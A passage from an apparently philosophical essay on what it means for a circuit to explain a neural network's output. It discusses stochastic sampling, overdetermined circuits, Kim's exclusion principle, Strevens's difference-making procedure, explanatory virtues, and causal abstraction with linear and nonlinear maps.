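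Even if a neuron with a tiny effect passes, we can distinguish it from a good circuit by how much each depends on H. Suppose we keep the circuit in its original state and let everything outside it take the state it has in either version of the sentence. If the rest of the network contributes 0.4 in one version and −0.4 in the other, "Anna" leads by 3 or 2.2, so the circuit determines which name is ahead across this range. If we instead keep only the neuron in its original state, everything else contributes 2.99 or −2.99. The lead is then 3 or −2.98, so the neuron doesn't determine which name is ahead.

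If the two versions are equally likely, the circuit's state gives "Anna" a probability of 100% and the neuron's state gives it 50%. On Mellor's view, the circuit therefore gives the better explanation, because explanations improve as they raise the probability of what they explain. Gijsbers thinks such probabilities are irrelevant to a single case, but he can still say that an explanation citing only the neuron gives very little understanding because it leaves almost everything to H. Mellor's measure is more useful to circuit researchers because they can calculate it for any circuit and any stated range.

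H therefore preserves the claim that a circuit explains one particular answer, but not that it explains the model's answers in general. On another sentence, the rest of the network might favour "Tom" by 3 and make the model answer wrongly, even though the circuit is in the same state. To explain that mistake, a researcher has to find out what changed outside the circuit.

### Background conditions and partial explanations

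People leave most of H out of everyday explanations. We say that a match lit because someone struck it, and don't mention the oxygen in the room. Gijsbers's contrasts suggest why this is reasonable. We are usually comparing the actual case with one in which nobody struck the match, and there was oxygen in both cases.

This gives us a way to decide what a circuit account can leave out. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running when they tested the indirect-object circuit. To find out whether the MLPs are like the oxygen a match needs to light, a researcher could hold the heads fixed and give the MLPs their activations from a sentence in which Mary and John swap roles. If "Mary" keeps its full lead over "John", the MLPs support the heads but don't help determine which name the network predicts. If the lead shrinks, they do help determine the name and belong in the explanation. Knocking out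 the MLPs can't distinguish these cases, since removing the oxygen would also stop the match from lighting.

A circuit may still partly explain an output that also depends on other components. Gijsbers would object that giving relevant information is not the same as explaining. Suppose someone asks why Kate won an essay prize rather than Frank, and we answer that she wrote a good essay. This is relevant, but if Frank's essay was also good, we haven't explained why she won. Similarly, if a head raised the logit of "Anna" by 2, we need to know what happened to the logit of "Tom" before we can explain why "Anna" came out ahead.

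This is partly a disagreement about the word "explain". But "partial" can also mean two different things:

- The circuit may fully explain part of the behaviour. If contributions add up, the circuit in our example explains 2.6 of the 3 logits.
- The circuit may be part of what explains the whole behaviour. Suppose a head produces a signal of 1.5 and an MLP doubles it, giving a lead of 3. Without either component, the lead would be zero, so we can't divide it into a part that the head explains and a part that the MLP explains.

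A score of 87% therefore doesn't always mean that the circuit explains 87% of something.

### When a random draw picks the token

So far, H has been part of a deterministic network. But the procedure that picks a token may use a random number. The procedure gives each token an interval whose length equals its probability, lays the intervals end to end between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose interval contains the random number.

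Suppose a story begins "The old cat was called", and the token "Milo" occupies the interval from 0.70 to 0.90, so its probability is 20%. The draw is 0.83, so the procedure picks "Milo". A researcher then ablates a circuit, which shrinks the interval to 0.70–0.71. The lost probability goes to tokens later in the order, so the same draw now picks one of those.

The circuit might explain the probability of "Milo", the fact that the procedure picked "Milo", or the fact that it picked "Milo" given that the draw was 0.83.

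The probability is the easiest case. The network is deterministic, so the circuit and the rest of the network together guarantee that the probability is 20%, and without the circuit it would be 1%. If mechanistic interpretability is about the network alone, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold, the probability is the only one of the three that it has to explain.

Explaining a single outcome is more controversial. Gijsbers compares such cases to radioactive decay. Half of any large sample of neptunium-229 decays in about four minutes. Physics can explain why a particular atom had a 75% chance of decaying within eight minutes, but not why it decayed after 6 minutes and 22 seconds, or even why it decayed within a hundred years. In Gijsbers's view, saying that it decayed "by chance" is admitting that there is no explanation.

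The others would say different things about "Milo" if we don't mention the draw:

- For Mellor, the circuit helps to explain the token in one sense, because it raises the probability from 1% to 20%. Smoking helps to explain a smoker's lung cancer in the same way, even though most smokers die of something else. But a probability of 20% is too low for an explanation in his more basic sense.
- Jeffrey and Salmon would say that the random process and its probabilities explain the token, and would have explained any other token equally well. The circuit belongs in the explanation because it affects the probabilities.
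- Lewis thought that we can explain a chance event, but not why a chance process had one outcome rather than another. We could therefore explain why the procedure picked "Milo", but not why it picked "Milo" rather than, say, "Felix".

Peter Railton agreed with Lewis that there is no answer to why one outcome occurred rather than another, because, as Gijsbers quotes him, "there is simply nothing more to be known". This may be true of atoms, but it isn't true of sampled tokens, since we can find out which random number was drawn. If the draw was 0.83 and "Milo" was assigned the interval from 0.70 to 0.90, the procedure had to pick "Milo". Even Gijsbers can accept this explanation, with the draw as H.

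We can use the draw to explain the token whether or not the draw was truly random. Software often calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, in which case the draw has a deterministic explanation too. If the number came from a truly random physical process, we couldn't explain the draw itself.

The table summarises what each view implies.

| View | Why the probability is 20% rather than 1% | Why "Milo", without the draw | Why "Milo", given the draw |
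|---|---|---|---|
| Gijsbers | Explained | Not explained | Explained |
| Mellor | Explained | Made more probable, but not enough for an explanation in the basic sense | Explained |
| Jeffrey and Salmon | Explained | Explained, as well as any other token would be | Explained |
| Lewis | Explained | Explained, but not why "Milo" rather than another token | Explained |

The entries in the last column are all the same because including the draw in the explanation leaves nothing to chance. Mellor notes that Jeffrey and Salmon also require an explanation to use all the suitable relevant data available. Under that requirement, a researcher who has a record of the draw would have to include it.

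One limitation of explaining a token by way of the draw is that the circuit doesn't make a difference for every draw that picks "Milo". If the draw had been 0.705, the procedure would have picked "Milo" with or without the circuit. The draws that pick "Milo" span an interval of length 0.20, and those that would pick it even without the circuit take up 0.01 of that length. So if we know only that the procedure picked "Milo", there is a 95% chance that the circuit made the difference.

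The explanation also depends on the order of the tokens, which may be unrelated to their meaning. For example, ablating a second circuit might take 0.15 of probability from tokens before "Milo" and give it to tokens after it. The probability of "Milo" would still be 20%, but its interval would now be 0.55 to 0.75, so a draw of 0.83 would no longer pick it. Given that draw, the second circuit affects which token is chosen, even though it doesn't affect how strongly the model favours "Milo". To understand why the model favours a token, we should explain the token's probability instead.

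### Do high probabilities explain better?

The random draw determines what happens in a single run, but researchers often want to explain how frequently a model does something. It then matters whether a high probability can explain an outcome without guaranteeing it.

Michael Strevens argues that high probabilities explain better than low ones. In a case that Gijsbers discusses, someone opens a small container of gas and the gas spreads through the room. Statistical mechanics, which explains how gases behave from the motions of their particles, makes this outcome overwhelmingly probable. If probabilities didn't matter to explanation, the theory would explain the gas staying in one corner just as well as it explains the gas spreading. Strevens objects that James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann would then have added nothing to the theory's explanatory power by showing that gases are very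 likely to spread.

Gijsbers answers that the explanation also needs the state in which the gas started, not just the theory. From a very unusual starting state, the gas would stay in the corner, and the theory together with that state would explain why. This reply works if the process is deterministic, but otherwise the starting state may leave both outcomes possible.

Mellor argues that we may be able to explain one fact about an outcome but not another. Suppose ten tosses of a fair coin all come up tails. The probability of not getting all heads was 1,023 in 1,024, while the probability of getting all tails was 1 in 1,024. Mellor thinks the coin's fairness explains why the tosses weren't all heads, but not why they were all tails.

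Taylor's two series of coin tosses, one with no heads and one with at least one head, raise the same issue. Jeffrey and Salmon would agree with her that the same facts about the coin explain both outcomes, but Mellor would say they explain only the second. Gijsbers would say they explain neither, since nothing hidden determined the outcomes. Taylor's example is therefore a problem only for realists who think we can explain both outcomes.

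For language models, the dispute matters most when we sample the same prompt many times. In a thousand independent runs, we would expect "Milo" about 200 times with the circuit and about 10 times without it. With the circuit, the chance of a count between 150 and 250 is greater than 99.9%. On Mellor's view, the circuit helps to explain why the count fell in that range. Gijsbers would disagree if the draws were truly random, because the count could have fallen outside it. He accepts the same consequence for radioactivity, where he thinks we can explain why about half of 10¹⁴ neptunium atoms were likely to decay in four minutes, but not why they did.

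Mellor's answer is closer to how people study models. A researcher who asks why a model gives a certain answer in a fifth of its runs wants to know what makes that answer so common. Gijsbers can say that the researcher has explained the answer's probability but not how often it appeared. But over a thousand runs, the observed share will almost certainly be close to the probability, and any difference comes from random sampling, not from the model.

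## Which circuit explains when several determine the same behaviour?

Several parts of a network can each guarantee the same output, so requiring an explanation to guarantee what it explains may not single out one explanation. This happens in the toy network with four hidden units, which outputs "yes" when the score z = 3h1 + 2h2 − 2h3 + h4 − 2 is above zero. On our input, every unit except h3 is on, so z is 4.

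We already know that h1 and h2 guarantee "yes" whatever the other units do. On this input, exactly two other minimal sets do the same:

- h1 on and h3 off
- h2 on, h3 off and h4 on

Each of the three sets keeps the score z at 1 or above. Each also makes a difference, because reversing all its units and leaving the other units alone lowers z to −1 and changes the answer to "no". So we can't use these tests for fixing and difference-making to determine which set explains the answer.

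The candidates change if we consider only states that inputs can produce, in which h3 is never on without h2. Then h1 fixes "yes" by itself, so the two pairs don't need h2 or h3. The only other minimal set is the triple of h2, h3 and h4, which doesn't include h1. As long as either h1 or the triple stays as it is, no reachable change to the other changes the answer.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several distinct causes, each sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such redundancy is very common in neural networks. One piece of evidence is that researchers can often remove parts of a trained model, or train a smaller model to imitate it, without much loss of performance. A researcher who ablates one component at a time can therefore miss some of the causes.

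### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many different explanations pass the field's usual tests. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively on logical operations. In their main example, a network learned the "exclusive or" of two inputs.

There are several ways to compute this. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately for "only the first" and "only the second", and answer 1 if either check succeeds. A mechanistic explanation has to identify which algorithm the network uses and where in the network it is. Méloux and colleagues describe two strategies for finding this out:

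- In "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit that gives the right answers on its own, then work out which algorithm its neurons carry out.
- In "what-then-where", they start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, they give one step the value it has on another input and insert the matching neurons' activations from that input. The algorithm and the network should still give the same output.

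The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the correct output every time. These circuits had 45,543 interpretations that matched their neurons to logical operations, an average of about 536 each. For the other strategy, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and a set of neurons, with at least one match for each algorithm.

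One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 or 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If we count any activation above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1. If we count only activations above 0.7, it computes whether both are 1. Both descriptions are true of the neuron's activation, and they conflict only if a researcher also claims that the rest of the network uses one distinction and not the other.

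As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what, and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. These medians exclude networks in which they found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. The circuit counts are too low, because in these experiments the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

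Two further results give conflicting evidence about larger models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several operations at once, the number of explanations fell, though not significantly further after four operations. A language model does far more than four things, so it may have fewer alternative explanations. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these.

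A realist would not count all of these tens of thousands of explanations as correct, because a circuit that works alone may not do the same thing in the intact network. The inputs also had only four basic combinations, so a circuit or an interpretation had few chances to fail. Passing these tests is weak evidence that a circuit is the right one, because so many others also pass.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

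Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports such a comparison for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue repeated sequences. For example, given A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model should predict D.

The inputs came from four sets of words, grouped by how common they were in the training text, and from a mixture of all four. The search removed connections one at a time if doing so barely changed the model's output. Three searches for each kind of input in each model gave 75 circuits.

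The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits for different groups shared on average 37% of their combined connections. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also slightly bigger. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that these models copy rare words by a different mechanism.

But two circuits for the same group were hardly more alike, with 39% in common, and the differences had little effect on what the circuits could do:

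- Some connections appeared in the circuits for only one kind of input. Adding these to the connections that all five kinds had in common raised accuracy on the other kinds by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches for the same kind of input. Yet across the models, circuits did about as well on the test data from another search as on their own.
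- When the researchers inserted activations from one group of words into a run on another, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time in the four larger models.

The last result is weaker evidence about the early steps of the computation, because the insertions that worked best were in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer.

A method that never detects different mechanisms would give similar results, so the researchers also tested theirs on models they knew had two. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same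 rule, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

The Pythia circuits therefore look like different samples of one mechanism. Their shared connections include most of the previous-token heads and induction heads that carry out copying. According to the paper, the samples may differ because the search is unstable, because several subgraphs work equally well, or because the model contains several independent pathways. The evidence supports the first two explanations, but confirming the third would require ablating several circuits together.

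### Trying to break a tie

If many circuits pass the usual tests, a stricter test might leave only one. The post series "Which Circuit is it?" tries this on another tiny network that computes "exclusive or". Two of its subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44, give the right answer for all four input combinations.

*How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, the second post, compares circuits only by their inputs and outputs. With slightly noisy inputs, the logits of circuit 44 seemed to follow the full network's more closely in one case, but circuit 34 agreed with the network's answers more often. Inputs far outside the training range, such as 10 instead of 1, didn't settle which circuit explains the network either. In a version of the network trained without noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another on unfamiliar ones.

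Interventions helped a little in choosing between the circuits. When the experimenters changed neurons inside the circuits to other ordinary values, circuit 34 tracked the changes in the full network's output slightly better than circuit 44 did. Extreme values were less useful because most circuits passed the test when the neurons inside them were pushed to their limits, and extreme values outside the circuits disrupted the behaviour whichever circuit was supposed to explain it.

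The experimenters then treated each circuit as a single component and swapped activations between runs on different inputs. Several circuits got perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only circuit 34 got the top score when they tested whether the rest of the network could restore the answer without it or spoil the answer despite it. But these tests identified only a set of neurons, because several versions of circuit 34 with the same neurons and different connections got the same scores.

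These tests are more informative than a preference for one diagram over another because they examine the circuit's role in the full network. Even so, they did not single out one circuit in a network with only two inputs and a handful of neurons.

### At most one complete explanation

A realist might expect there to be a fact about which circuit explains the behaviour. Kim (1990), in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, defends the principle of explanatory exclusion, that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. He was concerned with human action, where someone may raise her hand because she wants to vote, and also because certain neurons made her muscles contract.

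Kim accepted that one piece of behaviour can have both kinds of explanation, as long as they aren't both complete and independent. He thought the principle was plausible on any model of explanation except a "wholly fictionalist or instrumentalist view" (quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*). It is plausible for a realist because, if explanations report what determines an event, two complete and independent explanations would require two separate things that each fully determine it.

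The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* quotes a causal exclusion principle from 2005, which says that no single event can have more than one sufficient cause at a given time. The usual exception is overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a victim at once and either would have been fatal. So when two explanations of an event both seem correct, there are three ways to remove the conflict: one explanation may depend on the other, each may be partial, or the event may be overdetermined.

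An explanation that cites an algorithm does not conflict with one that cites the neurons carrying it out, because the algorithm depends on the neurons. For example, the same behaviour can be explained in terms of repeated names and in terms of attention heads, since the algorithm's steps happen only through what the heads do. *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (2016) notes that Kim once accepted mental explanations on similar grounds, because they depended on complete physical ones.

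But dependence doesn't help us choose between two algorithms that both match the same network, because each depends on the neurons and neither depends on the other. An algorithm that includes a step the network never uses is wrong about that step, however well it matches the activations.

The three sets in the toy network look more like partial explanations, because all four units feed into one sum. The three active units add 3, 2 and 1 to the score. The fourth, h3, is off and adds nothing, but it would have subtracted 2 if it had been on. Each set includes some of these facts. But whether the sets are "partial" depends on what "complete" means, and the philosopher Lee McIntyre points out that Kim recognised that his terms were ambiguous. All three sets are complete if a complete explanation is one that guarantees the answer, but none is if it has to include everything that contributed to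 the answer.

Many of the 85 "exclusive or" circuits must be partial in the same way. Every circuit must pass through both hidden layers, which have only three neurons each, so at most three circuits could have no neurons in common. Most of the 85 are therefore overlapping parts of one computation rather than separate causes of the answer.

If we consider only reachable states, the toy network's "yes" is overdetermined, because h1 and the triple are each enough to produce it, they share no units, and both are present on our input. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that the term usually refers to causes that aren't necessary for the effects they contribute to, which is true of both. We can't use the exclusion principle to dismiss either.

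Backup heads also make a circuit seem replaceable. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* classifies them as preemption rather than overdetermination, because one cause acts and thereby prevents another from acting, as with the two assassins. In practice, the two may differ only in degree, since a backup head could contribute a little in every run and more after an ablation.

### Do the rivals explain the same thing?

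Some of Kim's critics reply that explanations that seem to compete explain different things. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, argue that none of the standard versions of this reply fully succeeds. They were discussing explanations of human behaviour, where it is hard to say exactly what each explanation is about, but we can be more precise about what explanations of a network's behaviour are about.

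There are no rival sets if we ask why the score is exactly 4, because only the state of all four units together guarantees that score. Rival sets arise when we ask why the answer is "yes", because any score above zero gives that answer, regardless of its exact value. Several sets are each enough to guarantee such a score.

We can also ask why the network answers "yes" to our input and "no" to another one. If the other input gives (0, 0, 0, 1), h1 and h2 explain the difference in answers, because they are the only units that differ. If it gives (0, 1, 1, 1), h1 and h3 explain it. Two researchers who patch in activations from different inputs may likewise find different circuits and both be right.

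But comparisons like these don't always lead to a set that guarantees the answer. An input that gives (0, 1, 0, 0) also produces "no", and it differs from ours in h1 and h4. Having h1 and h4 on doesn't guarantee "yes" over all settings, since the score is 0 when h2 is off and h3 is on. No input can produce (1, 0, 1, 0), the state in which only the triple is reversed. We learn from such a comparison what made the difference between two inputs, which may not match any of the three sets.

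### One circuit, a shared core or several explanations

If several circuits still qualify after researchers have stated the question precisely, they could add requirements until only one passes. The obvious one is to prefer the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account. In the toy network, preferring the smallest circuit would rule out the triple but leave a tie between the two pairs. Over reachable states, it would select h1 and reject the triple, although the network contains both and either is enough to produce the behaviour.

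A better requirement would concern what the network actually does. Méloux and colleagues suggest causal abstraction, a theory that sets conditions for a simple causal model to summarise a more detailed one. In the form they recommend, the explanation must account for all the network's lower-level states, and a researcher must give a causal reason for leaving out any component. This would exclude a circuit that works alone but leaves out something important in the intact network. It would rightly allow both causes in a real case of overdetermination.

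Another option is to keep only what the candidates have in common, but this can discard too much. Any two of the toy network's three sets share exactly one unit, but no unit is in all three, so nothing would be kept. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five kinds of input recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Keeping the connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

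That larger core is a more reliable guide to the mechanism than a single search. But how often searches select a connection doesn't measure how much it contributes. If a model has two equally good routes, searches might select each half the time, so a majority vote could keep or drop either one by chance.

We can look for a shared algorithm instead of shared connections. Sun and Toneva try to detect one without first specifying it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs worked by sorting and two by counting, and Sun and Toneva made 100 networks from each program. They used the networks' activations to score how hard it was to tell their interpretations apart. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting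 programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

This is a promising way to show that circuits with different diagrams carry out the same algorithm. For trained language models, however, Sun and Toneva create new versions of a model by altering components outside its known circuit, which requires assuming that those components don't matter to the interpretation. That assumption is less certain if several circuits could have passed the same tests.

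Finally, researchers could accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may be reasonable if the purpose is to predict or control a network. Their example is a dispute over the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found, in which Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that their method still allowed prediction and manipulation. If someone needs only a reliable way to change an output, two incompatible accounts may both be useful. This is close to the instrumentalist view that Kim exempted from his principle, so a realist can accept that both accounts are useful without accepting that both are correct.

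A realist can accept several explanations as correct when they describe compatible facts, as the three sets in the toy network do. The sum of all four units' contributions explains the score on our input, and the sets explain why the answer would stay the same under many changes to that input. To get a "no", we have to break all three sets at once. Switching off h1 breaks both pairs but leaves the triple intact, so we also have to change a unit in the triple, for example by switching off h4. Someone who knew about only one of the sets might expect breaking it to be enough.

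## When does a determining circuit still fail to explain?

A network's weights and input together determine its output at least as completely as any circuit could. But few people would accept a list of every multiplication and addition as an explanation of why a model wrote "Anna".

### The whole computation as an explanation

A "straightforward explanation", in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, is a full record of what a network computes on one input. If the network f turns the input x into the output y, this record is a proof that f(x) = y.

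This record meets all four conditions in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability, since it is a testable causal account of real things inside the network, with no gaps. They still judge it a poor explanation, mainly because it is so complex.

For the toy network with four hidden units, the record fits on one line and explains the output quite well: z = 3 + 2 − 0 + 1 − 2 = 4, so the answer is "yes". For Llama 3.1 8B, which has about eight billion weights, the record would contain several billion multiplications per token of text. A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than two centuries to work through a single token.

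The record explains badly because it doesn't show which numbers matter. The list of weights has the same problem, so it explains no better, even though it covers every possible input rather than only one.

### Removing what makes no difference

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposes a procedure for finding the details that matter. We start with a true causal account that entails the outcome, then delete details or make them less specific as long as the account still entails it. Suppose a red ball weighing 140 grams hits a window at 20 metres per second and breaks it. We can delete the colour and replace the exact weight and speed with "heavy and fast enough to break the glass", but we can't delete the impact.

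The procedure works the same way on the toy network, whose score is z = 3h1 + 2h2 − 2h3 + h4 − 2. On our input, every unit except h3 is on.

1. We start with the state of all four units, which gives a score of 4.
2. We delete the state of h4. The score is now at least 3, so "yes" still follows.
3. We delete the state of h3. The score is at least 1, so "yes" still follows.
4. We try to delete h1 or h2, but without either one the score could be negative, so both stay.
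5. We make the weights less specific. The weights on h1 and h2 add up to 5, and the most that could count against "yes" is 4, made up of the constant 2 and the 2 that h3 can subtract. All that matters is that the first total is larger.

The result is that the network answered "yes" because h1 and h2 were on and together outweigh anything that could count against "yes". The same is true of many networks with different weights. Deleting the units in a different order would have left one of the other minimal sets from the previous section.

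The starting account has to be causal. Otherwise, we could start with a unit that always matches h1 but has no effect on the output, and still have it in the final account, as in the hexed salt example.

We also need a reason to stop making the description less specific. "The network was in one of the seven settings that give 'yes'" is less specific than our result and still entails the answer, but it explains nothing. Strevens therefore requires that all the cases a description covers lead to the outcome through much the same causal process. This limit is hard to apply to the toy network, because every route to "yes" passes through the same sum.

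Deleting components works badly when a behaviour depends on many small contributions. Suppose a thousand neurons each add 0.003 to the lead of "Anna" over "Tom", for a total of 3, and each could have subtracted 0.003 instead. We can delete 499 of them, because the other 501 guarantee that "Anna" is ahead whatever the 499 do. But any other 501 would do just as well, so which neurons we keep is arbitrary. "More than half of these neurons added to the lead of 'Anna'" is a better explanation, because it also guarantees the answer but doesn't suggest that some of the neurons were special. A list of components may be the wrong form of explanation for such a behaviour.

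### What makes one explanation better than another?

Strevens judges an explanation by whether each detail makes a difference. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a longer list of qualities, which they call explanatory virtues and draw from four sources. The Bayesian virtues concern how probable an explanation makes the data. Others come from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the physicist David Deutsch, and the nomological virtue comes from the idea that explanations should appeal to laws. The table applies the main virtues to the full record of a network's computation.

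| Virtue | Source | What it requires | Does the full record have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Bayesian, Kuhn | The explanation makes the observed data probable | Yes |
| Precision | Bayesian | Its predictions rule out many possible results | Yes |
| Unification | Bayesian, Kuhn | It connects separate observations | No |
| Consistency | Kuhn | It contains no contradictions | Yes |
| Simplicity | Kuhn | It is short, or posits few things | No |
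| Fruitfulness | Kuhn | It predicts data that nobody had when they formed it | No |
| Falsifiability | Deutsch, following Karl Popper | It makes testable predictions | Yes |
| Being hard to vary | Deutsch | Small changes to it make it worse | No |
| Lawfulness | Nomological | It appeals to general laws or principles | No |

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary, and the full record lacks all three.

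They define a virtue as a reliable sign that an explanation is true. But we know that every line of the full record is true, so its complexity can't make it a poor explanation by casting doubt on its truth. Simplicity must matter here for some other reason, and the obvious one is that people can understand and use a simple explanation.

The formulas for the virtues also need care. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure "co-explanation", the version of unification that applies to data we already have, as

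log [P(all the data | E) / product of P(each result | E)]

where E is the explanation. Suppose E implies that a model has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, but will get either both right or both wrong. If it gets both right, E gave that result a probability of 50%, compared with 25% if the answers were independent. The ratio is 2, so E scores one bit.

The full record gives every output a probability of 1, so the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. But a short algorithm that correctly predicts every output with certainty also scores zero. The formula therefore can't distinguish a unifying algorithm from a set of separate records, so we have to distinguish them by their simplicity.

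The formula for being hard to vary is more helpful. An explanation qualifies if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose the record gives one weight as 3.0147, and rounding it to 3 wouldn't change any answer. Rounding simplifies the record without making it less accurate, so the record is easy to vary. Strevens's procedure also removes detail like this, but it requires the simplified record to still guarantee the behaviour. This formula lets us accept a few errors if the explanation becomes much simpler, so it suits circuits that reproduce most but not all of a behaviour.

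Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit research does well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification and lawfulness. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few general principles about which circuits a network will contain. Induction heads are a partial exception, because models reuse them in many tasks.

### An explanation for whom?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that explanations are compressions that help people understand. Simplicity alone isn't enough. For example, they point out that a zip archive is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand.

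On this view, the best explanation depends partly on the audience. "An induction head copied the token" is a short explanation for someone who knows the term, but a newcomer needs several more sentences. It also depends on the intended use. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing the model's safety requires a much more exact one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is no such thing as interpreting a neural network, only interpreting it "at a given scale of precision".

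However, people can understand false explanations. The idea that a model detects which name occurs only once is easy to grasp whether or not it is true. We need a way to test whether a simple account matches the network.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction, the theory that Méloux and colleagues recommend, provides such a test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory in detail. A map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

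For example, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the two results.

On the input A A B B, both pairs are equal, so the answer is "yes". On A C B B, the left pair is unequal. If we run the algorithm on A A B B but replace the left pair's result with the one from A C B B, the answer changes to "no". If the network works the same way, some part of its activations should represent the left pair's result, and copying that part from the run on A C B B into the run on A A B B should also change the network's answer to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer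 as the altered algorithm.

The simplest map assigns a separate set of neurons to each step. But networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers also allow maps that describe the activations in new coordinates. Suppose two neurons have activations a = 3 and b = 1, and the network stores the left result in their sum. We can describe this state by the sum, 4, and the difference, 2. If the sum is 10 in the other run, we replace 4 with 10, keep the difference at 2, and translate back to get a = 6 and b = 4. In distributed alignment search, researchers train the map to make the network match the algorithm as often as possible.

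Geiger and colleagues show that activation patching, circuit analysis, steering and several other methods fit into this theory. The theory seems to provide what the full record lacked. The algorithm is short enough to understand, and the interventions test whether the network contains matching steps. Millière and Buckner note that the match can only be approximate in large networks.

### When the map does the work

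The map in the example is linear, since it only adds and subtracts activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if we allow any reversible map within each layer, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, given these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
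- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The theorem covers interventions that set each step to a value it could take on some input, or after other such interventions. Researchers normally use this version of the theory.

This holds, roughly, because a sufficiently complicated map can read any algorithm into the network. Each input leaves a unique trace in every layer, so the map can work out from the activations whatever the algorithm would have computed. For every output, there are also some activations that produce it, so the map can translate the altered state back into activations that give the required answer.

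Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the indirect-object task, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which checks whether the names occur in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The algorithm then picks the name that occurs only once.

With a complicated nonlinear map, the algorithm matched untrained, randomly initialised models of every size, with accuracy reaching 100%. It also closely matched the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complicated map, the algorithm matched it almost perfectly from the start. With linear maps, the match was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

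Sutter and colleagues found similar results on the four-item task, for which they trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons. The network solved the task more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the match with the algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the steps happen early. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared. The most complicated map reached a match of more than 80% even before the network was trained.

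These interventions control the models' answers, so the matches pass a demanding causal test. But an untrained model doesn't identify recipients. Training the map supplied that ability, and the model only had to turn different activations into different names. For a realist, the algorithm describes a process in the network and the map together, not in the network alone.

Even the nonlinear maps failed on one algorithm, whose only intermediate step copies the first item. Their accuracy stayed near 50% on the four-item task. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,000 examples, it matched more than 99% of them, but when they used 1.28 million, it matched no more than 55%. They suspect that the map was too small to represent the complicated function whose existence the theorem proves. The existence of a map therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it.

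### Which maps should count?

The theorem no longer applies if we allow only linear maps. In the indirect-object task, the accuracy of linear maps also roughly followed the model's performance as it learned, as we would expect if the maps were detecting something in the model. Linear maps are also preferable because a transformer component starts by multiplying its input by weights and adding the results, so it can easily pick up information that a linear map can find.

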